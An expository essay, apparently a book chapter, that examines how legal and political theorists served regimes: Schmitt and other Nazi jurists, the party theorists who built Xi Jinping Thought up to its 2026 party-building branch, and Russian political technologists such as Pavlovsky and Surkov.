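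Other Nazi jurists interpreted the new state differently. Otto Koellreutter, a constitutional lawyer at Munich, had backed the party before 1933 and regarded Schmitt as a latecomer. He complained that Schmitt's best-known idea, that politics consists in distinguishing friends from enemies, left out the people as a living community. He also wanted to call the new order a "national *Rechtsstaat*", or state under law, although Schmitt had associated the term *Rechtsstaat* with liberalism. Since both men accepted Hitler's supreme authority, it mattered little to Hitler who won. But the complaint about the people was dangerous for Schmitt, because his account of the constitution gave the people an unpolitical role, while Hitler had said that the people came first and that party and state merely served to preserve them.

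From 1934, *Deutsche Briefe*, a journal that German exiles published in Switzerland, supplied Schmitt's rivals with further evidence. Its co-founder Waldemar Gurian, once a close friend of Schmitt, reminded readers that Schmitt had had Jewish friends and had called National Socialism "organized mass insanity". Schmitt responded by becoming more extreme. He praised the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which deprived Jews of citizenship, as "the constitution of freedom", and in October 1936 he held a conference to drive the "Jewish spirit" out of German law. SS agents watching him concluded that he had organized the conference to save his position.

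On 2 December Schmitt wrote to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offering to help in the struggle against Judaism. The next day the SS journal *Das Schwarze Korps* rebuked him, and a week later it called his antisemitism a sham. He lost his party offices and the editorship of his law journal. Göring told the editor of *Das Schwarze Korps* to stop the attacks even if the evidence was accurate, because he would not let anyone disparage a man he had appointed. Schmitt kept his Berlin chair and turned to international law.

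Bendersky largely agrees with the SS about Schmitt's motives, and says Schmitt showed no antisemitism before joining the party. But Schmitt's diaries, published since Bendersky wrote, contain many antisemitic entries from the 1920s. Opportunism probably explains why he became so vocal an antisemite after 1934 better than it explains what he believed.

The regime did not need him. Huber published the standard account of its constitution three years later, and the SS had capable lawyers of its own, such as Reinhard Höhn and Werner Best. Even Frank was dispensable to Hitler, who took away all his legal posts in 1942 after he made several speeches against the regime's weakening of the courts, though he left him in charge of occupied Poland. Hitler's jurists, like Stalin's historians, struggled to find out what their ruler wanted them to write, and Hitler hardly wanted a legal doctrine at all.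 An official commission spent the years from 1934 to 1939 drafting a criminal code for the new state, but he never signed it, perhaps because he saw that judges could hold the government even to a Nazi code.

### Fraenkel's dual state

The lawyer Ernst Fraenkel wrote the best contemporary account of how the system worked. He was a Social Democrat from a Jewish family, and his war service allowed him to keep representing clients in Berlin until he fled in 1938. In *The Dual State*, first published in exile in 1941, Fraenkel (2017) argued that two states existed side by side in Germany. In what he called the normative state, courts and officials applied statutes in the ordinary way. In the prerogative state, the police and the party did whatever they thought the political situation required, without legal restraint.

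German companies could still enforce contracts and defend patents, and the economy depended on this. But the political authorities decided which matters counted as political, so the normative state survived in any field only as long as they left it alone. A person could lose its protection within hours. Pauer-Studer notes that the Gestapo often watched trials, and took defendants into custody after the court had acquitted them. Fraenkel thought that Jews had lost the protection of the normative state altogether.

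Fraenkel traced the prerogative state to the decree of February 1933. The Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights temporarily to restore public order. In a passage quoted in *Rechtfertigungen des Unrechts* (Pauer-Studer and Fink 2014), he wrote that the Nazis used this temporary and constitutional dictatorship to set up a permanent and unconstitutional one. The decree remained in force until 1945.

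Fraenkel's distinction helps to explain why so many lawyers kept working. A judge who spent his days on wills and rents could tell himself that he served the law. The distinction also shows how Schmitt's article misled readers, by describing the prerogative state quite accurately but calling it justice. The theory fits the 1930s better than the war years, when the police steadily took over more of the courts' work. In September 1942 the justice minister agreed with Himmler to hand over convicts with long sentences to be worked to death, and from that November the SS took over the prosecution of Poles and Jews.

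### Did positivism leave lawyers defenceless?

In 1946 Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former justice minister who had lost his chair at Heidelberg in 1933, blamed German lawyers' compliance with the Nazi regime on legal positivism. This is the view that a rule is law if the proper authority enacted it, whether or not it is just. He argued that learning that "a law is a law" had left the lawyers defenceless against criminal statutes. He proposed that a statute should give way once its conflict with justice becomes intolerable, and that a statute that deliberately rejects equality is not law at all.

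Radbruch's explanation does not fit the theorists, because they rejected positivism, as Pauer-Studer (2025) documents in *Im Namen von »Führer« und »Volk«*. They wanted law to express values such as loyalty, honour, community and racial purity. In his August article, Schmitt dismissed law without roots in the people's life as "a positivistic weaving together of compulsory norms which a clever criminal scorns". When the Nazis removed Hans Kelsen, the leading positivist of the time, from his chair at Cologne in 1933, Schmitt was the only law faculty colleague who refused to sign a petition for him.

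Schmitt had good reason to oppose literal readings of statutes, since by the plain wording of the criminal code the killings of 30 June 1934 were murder until 3 July. Balássy (2026), in *A jogállam mint a jogállam felfüggesztésének igazolása*, examines another article Schmitt published that year, which told lawyers that no text deserves attention apart from its spirit. The old statutes could stay on the books, because the new order would determine what they meant. He also redefined legal certainty to depend on the strength of the state and not on the wording of the law, and said that the state's enemies had no right to find it predictable. He thought a lawyer who insisted on the wording was fighting for the old order.

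Radbruch's explanation works better for ordinary judges and prosecutors. Once the law of 3 July existed, a prosecutor who believed that a law is a law had to close his files. But judges were often willing to go beyond the statutes, as they did in Charell's case. From June 1935 they could punish an act that no statute covered if it resembled a crime and "healthy popular feeling" demanded it. A positivist would have had to apply that rule too, since the cabinet had properly enacted it, but it let him look beyond the text to popular feeling. Radbruch had no motive to excuse himself, but his account was convenient for lawyers who had served the regime, because they could say that their training had left them no choice.

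Scholars also dispute whether Nazi statutes were law at all. In *Recht im Unrecht*, the legal historian Michael Stolleis distinguishes a moral answer, under which only rules with good content count as law, from a formal one. On the formal view, if the constitution provides only that the Führer's will is law, then whatever the state commands in accordance with his will is law. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended positivism in 1958, arguing that people see their choices more clearly if they can say that something is law but too wicked to obey. His American critic Lon Fuller replied that a system of secret and retroactive rules, such as the one that excused the killings of 1934, fails as law whether or not it is just.

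### After 1945

The Allies hanged Frank in 1946 for his crimes in Poland. They held Schmitt for more than a year, questioned him at Nuremberg and released him without charge. He never taught at a university again, but younger scholars visited him in his home town of Plettenberg, and he went on publishing into his eighties.

Huber waited longer than most of his colleagues to return. According to the biographical article *Ernst Rudolf Huber*, the association of public-law scholars excluded him in 1956, and he did not become a full professor again until 1962. By then he had begun an eight-volume history of the German constitution since 1789, which became a standard work. Other constitutional lawyers who had written for the regime, including Ernst Forsthoff and Ulrich Scheuner, became leading authorities on West Germany's democratic constitution. In 1933 Forsthoff had taken over the Frankfurt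 chair of Hermann Heller, a Jewish socialist who died in exile that year.

Larenz returned to his chair at Kiel and moved to Munich in 1960. That year he published a textbook on legal method, from which generations of German students learned how judges should interpret statutes. Section 1 of the Civil Code, which he had wanted to replace, still provides that every human being acquires legal capacity at birth.

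## Party theorists and the making of Xi Jinping Thought

The Chinese Communist Party expects each of its leaders to add to its doctrine, and it employs permanent staff to help them. The Central Policy Research Office drafts the leadership's main speeches and documents. The Central Party School in Beijing trains senior officials and studies theory and policy, and the Publicity Department supervises how newspapers and publishers present this doctrine. Since Xi Jinping became general secretary in November 2012, these bodies have built up "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", and they were still adding to it in December 2026.

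### From speeches to the constitution

The process usually starts with speeches, which the leader's staff draft or edit. Theorists pick out recurring phrases, group them under numbered headings and settle on a name. Once the leadership approves the wording, officials repeat it exactly, much as Soviet officials did, because readers may take different wording as a sign that policy has changed.

In October 2017 a party congress wrote Xi Jinping Thought into the party charter, and in March 2018 the national legislature added it to the preamble of the state constitution. The same amendments abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which Xi also held. The charter already named Mao Zedong Thought and Deng Xiaoping Theory, and by party convention a "thought" ranks above a "theory". The party had added Deng's name only after he died, and the ideas of Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led the party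 between Deng and Xi, appear in the charter without their names. Xi was the first leader since Mao whose name entered the charter while he was in office, and anyone who opposed his policies now risked seeming to oppose the charter.

In November 2021 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the party's history, the third in a hundred years. Mao had used the first, in 1945, to confirm his leadership, and Deng had used the second, in 1981, to admit Mao's errors while keeping Mao's thought as doctrine. The third called Xi the principal founder of Xi Jinping Thought and declared that the party had established both his position as its core and the guiding role of his ideas. Officials must affirm these "two establishes". The reasoning is close to circular, since officials study the Thought because of Xi's authority, and the Thought requires them to follow Xi.

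After adopting Xi Jinping Thought at its 2017 congress, the party began to teach it. Within two months of the congress it had approved ten research centres for the Thought, and from 2021 children studied it from primary school onwards. The Central Party School wrote a textbook for officials, which a US Air Force institute translated into English as *Basic Issues of Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2023).

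Theorists may extend an idea for years after the speech that introduced it. At a meeting in 2014, Xi told officials to protect "non-traditional" as well as military security, and listed areas from politics and culture to ecology and nuclear power. The official textbook on this idea appeared on the meeting's eighth anniversary, and the Center for Strategic Translation's *Persevere in placing political security in the predominant position* notes that the list has kept growing. Each addition gives officials grounds to treat another subject as a matter of state security.

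### What the doctrine holds

Xi's central claim is that China has entered a new era in which it will become a strong, modern socialist country by the middle of the century, and that only the party can lead it there. The 2017 version set out fourteen commitments. The first, in the Marine Corps Association's list, is that the party leads all forms of work in China. Others cover the law, the environment, the army and reunification with Taiwan.

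The 2017 congress also changed what Marxists call the principal contradiction, the conflict that defines a stage of a society's development and therefore sets the party's priorities. Since 1981, the party had defined it as the gap between people's needs and backward production, which made growth the top priority. Xi redefined it as the gap between people's wish for a better life and "unbalanced and inadequate development". Officials can use the new definition to justify putting clean air, equality or security ahead of growth.

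Xi uses the "two integrations" to explain where the doctrine comes from. The first, integrating Marxism with Chinese conditions, goes back to Mao, who needed to justify a revolution based on peasants when Marx had expected one led by industrial workers. Xi added the second in July 2021, joining Marxism to China's "fine traditional culture". This was a considerable reversal, because Mao's party had run a national campaign against Confucius in the 1970s.

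Theorists carry out the second integration by finding the party's ideas in old texts. They treat the classical saying that the people are the foundation of the state as a forerunner of Xi's "people-centred" policy. The saying suits the party because it obliged rulers to look after the people without giving the people a say in who ruled. Xi also likes to quote the Ming philosopher Wang Yangming on the unity of knowing and doing, often to tell officials to practise what they preach. An article published on the Marxism Research Network, a website of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, turns these remarks into a theory of knowledge and calls it the "epistemological foundation" of the entire Thought.

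The second integration adds what Weber called tradition to the older claim that the party's authority rests on science. In effect, it also follows Beetham's advice by building on beliefs that many Chinese people already hold. But the tradition includes Mencius, who denied that killing a tyrant was regicide. The word "fine" lets the party decide which parts count.

### The new branch of 2026

The party had already named branches of the Thought for the economy, the military, diplomacy, the environment, law and culture. On 15 June 2026 it announced "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building", which covers how the party trains, organizes and disciplines its own members. The meeting's chairman, according to Zhang (2026), in *Xi's thought on governing the party announced as new official doctrine*, was Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. Xinhua's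 *National conference on Party building held in Beijing* (2026) gives the fourteen points, which in plain terms are these:

1. The party's leadership is the defining feature of Chinese socialism.
2. The Central Committee leads the whole party from the centre.
3. The party governs itself fully and strictly.
4. Members stay true to the party's founding mission.
5. Political building, which mainly means loyalty to the leadership, comes before other party work.
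6. The party unites its members through its latest theories.
7. Members strengthen their sense of duty as communists.
8. Party bodies at all levels work together and carry out decisions.
9. The party trains officials who are capable of achieving national rejuvenation.
10. It keeps improving its members' conduct over the long term.
11. It enforces strict discipline in every respect.
12. It makes officials afraid to take bribes, unable to take them and unwilling to.
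13. It runs itself by written rules.
14. Party bodies and their leaders take political responsibility for strict self-governance.

Little of this was new. In 2023 the party had summarized Xi's "important thought" on the subject in thirteen points, and the last of the fourteen commitments of 2017 was strict governance of the party. But the status of these ideas changed. *Xi codifies his doctrine for running the Party* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, points out that the party now presents the fight against corruption as a standing feature of government rather than a temporary drive. The firm expects officials to become more cautious, because the party can punish them for doing nothing as well as for disloyalty. A future leader who wanted to relax the campaign would have to explain why a permanent principle no longer applied.

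Three days after the meeting, a central notice required party committees at every level to organize training, as Xinhua's *CPC members urged to study, implement Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building* (2026) reported. By 23 June, Fan (2026), a political scientist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was explaining the new branch to foreign audiences on the website of the state broadcaster CGTN.

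On 2 July the Party School and Xinhua, the state news agency, published a joint report. Its launch notice, *Contemporary Features and Global Significance of Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building*, credits the doctrine to the "collective wisdom" of the party and the people and bases it on both integrations. The report also recommends the doctrine to political parties elsewhere, especially in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Think tank report elaborates on features, significance of Xi Jinping Thought* (2026). Eight days later, at an international symposium in Beijing on Xi Jinping Thought as a whole, Li Shulei, the head of the Publicity Department, told foreign guests that they had to study it to understand contemporary China (Xinhua, *Studying Xi Jinping thought key to understanding contemporary China, senior official says*, 2026).

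Xinhua's *Senior CPC official stresses building the Party stronger* (2026) reported that the party's Organization Department opened a research centre for the new branch at the end of August. The department handles senior appointments, so the officials who study the doctrine of loyalty there are colleagues of those who decide on promotions.

In October the Central Committee endorsed the new branch and adopted a long resolution on the party's self-governance. The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (People's Daily Online, 2026) claims that the party has found two answers to a question from 1945, when the educator Huang Yanpei asked Mao how the communists would escape the rise and decay that had overtaken every dynasty. Mao answered that they would let the people supervise the government, and Xi has added "self-reform", in which the party finds and corrects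 its own faults.

The party has acted on self-reform, punishing millions of its members since 2012, including members of the Politburo. Only 162 of the 205 full members elected in 2022 attended the October meeting, and purges probably account for most of the absences. But the party investigates, judges and sentences its own officials in these cases. Xi's second answer therefore has the same weakness as James VI's argument, which left the king as the only judge of his own conduct. Mao's answer would make the people an outside judge, but China has no contested national elections or independent courts through which they could judge the party.

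### Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Li Shulei

Wang Huning was a politics professor at Fudan University in Shanghai before he worked for any leader. In 1986 he wrote that the Cultural Revolution, Mao's decade of purges and mob violence, happened partly because China lacked institutions strong enough to prevent it. Two years later he argued that a modernizing country needs strong central leadership, and that China had lost its old values without acquiring new ones. He then spent six months in the United States. In *America Against America* (1991) he admired the country's technology and much of its political order, but thought individualism was dissolving the shared values that held it together.

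In 1995 Jiang Zemin's circle brought Wang Huning to the Central Policy Research Office, which he ran from 2002 to 2020. Outside scholars credit him with a large part in Jiang's "Three Represents", Hu's "Scientific Outlook on Development" and Xi Jinping Thought. The drafting is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences are his. He joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2017 without ever having governed a province.

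The three leaders wanted different things. Jiang used the Three Represents to admit private business owners to the party, whereas Xi has extended the party's reach inside their companies. Wang's early essays suggest that he could sincerely justify both because he has always wanted a strong centre and a common set of values, and found something to support in each leader. If so, Xi has come closest to what Wang wanted. We can't tell whether Wang persuaded Xi or Xi kept him because they already agreed, and the same is true of Gorbachev and his advisers. Either way, the abolition of the term limit in 2018 is hard to reconcile with Wang's 1986 essay, since the limit was one of the institutions meant to prevent another Mao. Wang stopped publishing as a scholar when he entered government, and has not explained the apparent change in his views.

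Cai Qi, an administrator who worked under Xi in the provinces, runs the party's General Office, which makes him in effect Xi's chief of staff. In June 2026 he also became head of the Party School. Reuters called the combination "a rare concentration of power". Xi and Hu Jintao each headed the school while heir apparent, as The Star's *Why the new party academy role* (2026) notes, but Cai is 70, only two years younger than Xi.

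In July Cai told the heads of party schools that their mission was to train people and to advise the party on policy, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official urges Party schools to break new ground* (2026). He also wanted the schools to help build a corps of loyal officials. Giving advice can conflict with fostering loyalty, because a useful adviser sometimes has to report that a policy has failed. Xinhua's report on the Central Party School ceremony (2026) says that at the opening of the autumn term he told students to learn the reasons for the new doctrine as well as its contents, but he did not invite them to consider whether those reasons were good.

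Li Shulei has a more scholarly background. He entered Peking University at fourteen, became a literary scholar, and was a vice-president of the Party School while Xi headed it. His department now directs much of the teaching and promotion of the Thought. In November 2026 he gave the keynote speech at a forum on foreign research into the Thought. The forum drew nearly 650 participants from more than 80 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *Forum on overseas studies of Xi Jinping Thought* (2026). Foreign praise for the Thought may matter most to Chinese readers.

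### Whether the doctrine guides policy

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, argued in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that Xi believes what he says and that his doctrine, which Rudd calls Marxist nationalism, drives policy. In his account, Xi has moved politics and the economy to the left, towards party control, and foreign policy towards a more assertive nationalism. Rudd's best evidence is that the doctrine changed before the policies did, so someone who had read it closely would have been less surprised by them than most investors were. Xi redefined the principal contradiction in 2017, and in 2020 and 2021 his government restrained the big technology companies, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and campaigned for "common prosperity".

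In *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2023), the political scientists Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung describe Xi as much more of a Leninist than a Marxist, interested above all in a disciplined party that leads everything and in his own supremacy within it. They expect the doctrine to shape what China does, and disagree with Rudd mainly about how much its Marxism matters.

Rudd's evidence shows that the doctrine predicts policy, but Xi may be announcing in theoretical language what he has already decided to do. In that case foreign governments should still read it, even though it does not influence him. A better test of its influence is whether it keeps him from dropping a policy that has become too damaging. For almost three years officials presented strict Covid controls as proof that the party put people's lives first. In December 2022, after protests and with the economy suffering,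 the leadership dropped most of the controls within weeks and said that the new policy served the people too. The doctrine did not prevent the reversal, and theorists had no trouble using it to justify the change.

Welfare is stronger evidence for Rudd's view. In 2021 Xi warned against "welfarism" that would support lazy people, and his government has since been reluctant to give households much cash, although many economists have blamed weak consumer spending for slow growth. Xi's belief seems to have outlasted some good objections. It is not particularly Marxist, but any official who opposes a benefit can quote it because it appears in Xi's published works.

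The loyalty explanation accounts better for the amount of study and repetition. According to Asia Society's *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance*, political loyalty now largely means personal commitment to Xi, yet few junior officials get to know him, so they depend on senior patrons to vouch for them. Studying the Thought gives them another way to show commitment, though a weak one, since everybody else is doing it. There is little left to dispute in the branch on party building, because the policy there is itself to control officials.

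### How much room theorists have

Xi's *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee* (2026) describes how the party wrote the October resolution. Xi headed the drafting group, with Wang, Cai and the party's discipline chief, Li Xi, as his deputies. Sixteen institutions studied 23 questions. On 3 August the leadership circulated a draft to selected party members, including retired officials, and later consulted people outside the party. Xi said the drafters had considered every suggestion and accepted as many as they could.

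Specialists evidently had some chance to affect the details but much less to affect the subject, because the leadership asked regions and departments for their views on it on 31 January, six days before the drafters' first full meeting. Xi reported that everyone agreed with the choice, and he gave no example of a suggestion that had changed the text. Tang Fangyu, the veteran theorist who now runs the Policy Research Office, told reporters that Xi had played a "decisive role", according to Xinhua's *Xi plays decisive role in drafting CPC leadership's resolution* (2026), though Tang would probably have said so whatever Xi's role had been. Xi was more modest about the doctrine behind the resolution, leaving his own name out of the doctrine's title and, like the July report, crediting it to collective wisdom.

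Theorists have more freedom on practical questions. In the days after the October meeting, the China Daily column *What Theorists Say* (2026) carried pieces on the root causes of corruption and on party discipline, which suited the new resolution. It also carried one on strengthening social security to raise consumption, which is close to the subject of Xi's warning. A writer can argue for this as a way to achieve Xi's goals, but presenting it as a correction of Xi would be far more dangerous. In 2020 the Party School expelled Cai Xia, a retired professor, from the party and cancelled her pension after a recording circulated in which she likened Xi to a mafia boss.

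Theorists can also add to the doctrine much more easily than they can remove from it. Stalin had a single official history and never managed to update it. Xi's staff issue new branches and volumes, so they can respond to events without declaring an earlier text wrong. On 3 December 2026 the party announced a collection of 86 recent documents for members to study, 41 of them by Xi, according to Xinhua's *China publishes selection of key articles, documents since 20th Party congress* (2026).

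The Party School once helped the party move away from Mao's policies. After Mao died in 1976, his successor Hua Guofeng committed the party to upholding whatever Mao had decided. Hu Fuming, a philosophy lecturer in Nanjing, drafted an article on his own initiative arguing that practice is the only test of truth. Staff at the school, which Hu Yaobang then ran from day to day, helped to rewrite it and published it in their internal journal in May 1978, and the national newspapers took it up. Officials could now abandon Mao's policies while quoting Mao, who had said much the same about practice. The article succeeded largely because Deng, who was competing with Hua for power, backed it. A lecturer attempting this today would need protection from a rival leader and approval from the school, whose president runs Xi's office.

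## Political technologists and made-to-order ideology in Russia

The Chinese party needs a doctrine, but Article 13 of Russia's constitution, in force since 1993, forbids any official or compulsory ideology. In December 1999, shortly before Boris Yeltsin resigned and made him acting president, Vladimir Putin also wrote that he was against restoring a state ideology "in any form". Evans (2008), in *Power and Ideology*, considers this text the most important statement of Putin's outlook. Yet since September 2023 first-year university students in Russia have had to take a course on the values of Russian civilization.

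Much of the official thinking in the years between came from political technologists, hired specialists who design parties, campaigns, narratives and ideologies for those in power.

### A trade that grew out of elections

Yeltsin began 1996 so unpopular that the Communist candidate looked likely to win that summer's presidential election. Gleb Pavlovsky, a former dissident who had spent time in internal exile in the 1980s, was one of the consultants who helped Yeltsin win. Pavlovsky's firm, the Foundation for Effective Politics, also ran Putin's campaign in 2000, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Gleb Pavlovsky, political scientist and former Putin’s campaign strategist, dies at 71* (2023). Pavlovsky later said that a campaign in the 1990s could not rely on social groups or on the administration: "So you drew a picture" (quoted in Wilson, *Political technology*).

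Andrew Wilson, a British specialist on Ukraine, distinguishes these people from Western spin doctors, who present events to their client's advantage. Technologists also build the parties and stage the contests. The Wilson Center's *Virtual Politics and the Corruption of Post-Soviet Democracy*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2006, lists five of their methods:

- They use compromising material to blackmail or discredit opponents.
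- They use the powers of the state to help the government's candidates and obstruct the others.
- They borrow KGB techniques, such as planting false members in a rival party or running a "double" whose name resembles a popular candidate's.
- They create parties that exist only to take votes from real ones. In the 2007 parliamentary election, Civic Force won 1.05 per cent, which was useless to Civic Force but helped to hold the liberal party Yabloko to 1.6 per cent.
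- They give each election a *dramaturgiia*, a story with an enemy in it. Their enemies were the Communists in 1996, the Chechens in 1999–2000 and the oligarchs, Russia's richest businessmen, in 2003–04.

Wilson calls this kind of politics "dry", because it lets a regime function without an ideology and move easily from one option to another. The Bulgarian political scientist Ivan Krastev, whom he cites, thinks authoritarian regimes may even be more stable this way, since an official ideology gives the opposition something to mobilize against.

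Technologists had services to sell, so they had reason to exaggerate what they could do. Putin was also popular partly because Russians' real incomes roughly doubled during his first two terms. The methods sometimes failed. In 2004 Pavlovsky worked in Ukraine for Viktor Yanukovych, the Kremlin's preferred candidate for president. The technologists presented the election as a choice between East and West. But after officials rigged the count, crowds in Kyiv treated the election as a matter of fraud and corruption, and Yanukovych lost the rerun.

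### Surkov's sovereign democracy

Those protests, the Orange Revolution, gave the Kremlin a reason to want more than a new story for each election. In February 2006 Vladislav Surkov, Putin's deputy chief of staff and formerly the oligarch Mikhail Khodorkovsky's public-relations man, told activists of the ruling party, United Russia, that their country was a "sovereign democracy". Krastev, in openDemocracy's *'Sovereign democracy', Russian-style*, explains the idea as Moscow's answer to the mixture of popular and foreign pressure that had succeeded in Ukraine. It was also a response to criticism of Russia's record on democracy from Western governments, especially from US Vice-President Dick Cheney, before Russia hosted the G8 summit that July. Surkov told foreign reporters that such critics talked about democracy while thinking about Russia's natural resources.

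Surkov set out the argument that November in the article "Nationalization of the Future". He began with the individual, whose dignity, he argued, requires that his nation also be free. He held that democracy is the people's supreme and independent power, so a people that takes direction from abroad does not really have it. He then defined sovereign democracy as a political life in which the Russian nation alone chooses, forms and directs the authorities, for the sake of everyone's welfare, freedom and justice.

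When critics said that democracy needs no adjective, he replied that earlier societies had called themselves democratic while excluding women and trading in slaves, so people have always had to specify which kind they meant. He added that US secretary of state Warren Christopher and European Commission president Romano Prodi had both used the phrase "sovereign democracies".

Christopher and Prodi meant only independent states that were democratic. Surkov's main argument shows, at most, that foreigners should not choose Russia's government. His critics doubted that Russians were choosing it. His own definition supports them, because a nation does not choose its authorities if officials decide which parties may compete.

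The dates also suggest that sovereign democracy was a rationalization, since the Kremlin had abolished direct elections for regional governors more than a year before Surkov's speech. In early 2005 Pavlovsky, standing in for Surkov, told a small audience that this and other new rules would "block an idiot's path to power", a reason unrelated to the dignity of nations. Vladimir Frolov recalled the remark in The Moscow Times' *Rise and Fall of Surkov's Sovereign Democracy*.

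Some of the sharpest objections to the term "sovereign democracy" came from inside the elite. Dmitry Medvedev, then first deputy prime minister, said that adding a qualifier gave democracy "a strange taste". The former prime minister Yevgeny Primakov warned that officials could use the phrase to deny the separation of powers. United Russia left the term out of its draft programme, according to The Moscow Times' *United Russia Pans 'Surkov Democracy'*, but later took up the concept again.

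In June 2007 Surkov discussed his article with philosophers at the Russian Academy of Sciences, who published the exchange as *Democracy for Russia, Russia for Democracy* (2008). Erikh Solovyov complained that Surkov had written in the style of a video clip, with metaphors in place of proofs, and suggested that he show the institute his drafts earlier, while they still troubled him. Valentina Fedotova feared that the word "sovereign" could erase the difference between democracy and its absence. Surkov replied cheerfully that the term did not matter much to him, that it was all the better if it provoked people, and that complete clarity was probably beyond human powers.

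Readers disagreed about where Surkov's ideas came from. Krastev saw the influence of Carl Schmitt and of François Guizot, a nineteenth-century French prime minister who held that sovereignty belonged to reason, not to the voters. *Sovereign Democracy* (2007), from Russia in Global Affairs, pointed to the émigré philosopher Ivan Ilyin and to a mixture of Rousseau and Hans Morgenthau, the American theorist of power politics. Surkov probably took phrases that suited him without working through anyone's theory.

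*‘Sovereign Democracy’ and the Politics of Ideology in Putin’s Russia* describes how the concept of sovereign democracy dominated Russian political discussion from 2006 to 2008 and then faded. By then the elections it was meant for were over, there had been no revolution, and Medvedev, who disliked the term, had become president. Nobody had to explain the change, whereas Soviet theorists had to explain why communism would arrive later than promised.

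A doctrine that a ruler can drop so easily cannot restrain him. Solovyov had told the meeting that Putin's refusal to seek a third term might prove his greatest service. Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, and in 2020 he had the constitution amended so that he could stay until 2036. In his article, Surkov condemned Russia's old habit of squandering its people, and he told the philosophers a story about Stalin sending infantry across uncleared minefields. By mid-2025 the British government estimated that more than a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded in Ukraine.

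### The essay on Putin's lasting state

Surkov tried again in a February 2019 newspaper essay, which *‘Putin’s brain’ an echo of absolute tyrants* (Pirchner, 2019) prints in English. He wrote that Russia had had four great forms of state, founded by Ivan III, Peter the Great, Lenin and Putin, and that Putin's would last for decades and probably for centuries. He argued that Western voters have only the illusion of choice because a hidden "deep state" governs them. Russia, he wrote, has no deep state because it displays its police and military power openly. He said it has a "deep people" instead, whom opinion polls cannot reach but Putin knows how to hear.

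In 2006 Surkov said that sovereign democracy did not differ from European democracy in its basic tenets. In 2019 he compared the institutions Russia had borrowed from the West to a dress uniform, worn for strangers but not at home. Russia's other institutions, he wrote, matter only through their connection with the leader. This was probably a more accurate description of the system than the earlier one, but a weaker justification for it. If surveys and campaigns cannot reach the deep people, nobody can check whether Putin has understood them. Ernst Rudolf Huber had used a similar argument to protect Hitler from German voters.

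In The Christian Science Monitor's *When Putin goes, will Putinism persist?*, the political scientist Nikolai Petrov called Putinism a cynical search for majority support, not an ideology. MEMRI's *Dugin vs. Surkov* reports that the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin called Surkov a "resourceful manager" and accused the elite of wanting to preserve itself after Putin. Surkov conceded that the real Putin was hardly a Putinist. He lost his Kremlin post a year later.

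### From messages to lessons

In his July 2021 essay "On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians", Putin argued that the two are one people, that the Bolsheviks had created modern Ukraine largely on historically Russian land, and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. Even if his medieval history were sound, it would not settle whether Ukrainians are a nation now. In December 1991 more than 90 per cent of those who voted in Ukraine's referendum chose independence, with majorities in every region, including Crimea. Surkov's principle that a nation alone should choose its authorities would have protected Ukraine too, but he had allowed for exceptions, writing in 2006 that many countries do not aim at real sovereignty and live under the protection of others.

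The Defence Ministry added Putin's essay to soldiers' political training, and seven months after the essay appeared he invaded Ukraine. His army tried to take Kyiv with a force far too small to hold a hostile country, which makes sense if he expected Ukrainians to welcome it or give in. Flattering intelligence reports may also have misled him. But if he believed his essay, this is a rare case of doctrine affecting a ruler's conduct, and the doctrine made his judgement worse.

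The war also brought doctrine into the classroom. Universities had taught Surkov's speeches before, as when one in Moscow made them required reading in 2007, according to Russian Life's *Surkov's National Idea* (2007). The course that began in September 2023, "Foundations of Russian Statehood", is compulsory in every field of study. It presents Russia as a separate civilization with its own values. Alexander Kharichev, a Kremlin official who had spent years managing elections, published the scheme behind it with three co-authors in 2022. They called it the "pentabasis" and matched five levels of life with five values:

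| Level | Value |
|---|---|
| Person | Creative work |
| Family | Tradition |
| Society | Agreement |
| State | Trust in its institutions |
| Country | Patriotism |

Kharichev and his colleagues presented the scheme as a result of research into what Russians already value, much as a campaign manager studies voters before choosing a slogan. But the scheme contains only an instruction to students to trust the state's institutions, without any argument that those institutions deserve trust. Putin had already signed a decree in November 2022 with another list, of seventeen "traditional values", among them mercy, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

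Vladimir Medinsky, a former public-relations man who became minister of culture and then a presidential aide, took charge of school history. He and Anatoly Torkunov, the head of Moscow's diplomatic university, wrote new textbooks for the last two years of school in under five months, and schools began using them in September 2023. The book for the final year justifies the war in Ukraine. Medinsky had argued in his 2011 doctoral dissertation that weighing a historical work against Russia's national interests provides an absolute standard of its truth.

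Medinsky has applied this standard in public. The director of the state archive, Sergei Mironenko, showed that a famous wartime story, in which 28 soldiers died stopping German tanks outside Moscow, was largely a journalist's invention. Medinsky answered that the story would be a sacred legend even if someone had made up all of it, whereas Stalin had insisted that the record supported him. Mironenko lost his post in 2016.

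Officials avoid an open conflict with Article 13 by speaking of values and a "worldview" instead of an ideology. Alexander Bastrykin, the head of the federal Investigative Committee, has called for amending the constitution to permit a state ideology. Parliament cannot amend the chapter containing Article 13 by itself, so the change would require a special assembly and perhaps a referendum. The Kremlin has found it easier to teach the doctrine without calling it an ideology.

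### How much Dugin matters

Pirchner wrote that people called Surkov "Putin's brain", but Western writers have more often used that name for Dugin. In *Foundations of Geopolitics* (1997), Dugin argued that Russia must lead a Eurasian empire against the Atlantic powers, and that an independent Ukraine was a danger to it. He can look like the source of Russia's policy because Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

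But the same book recommended breaking up China, returning the Kuril Islands to Japan and offering Kaliningrad to Germany. Putin has kept both territories and made China his most important partner. Many Russian officers and politicians wanted to control Ukraine without any prompting from Dugin, so the match between his book and this one policy is weak evidence that he caused it.

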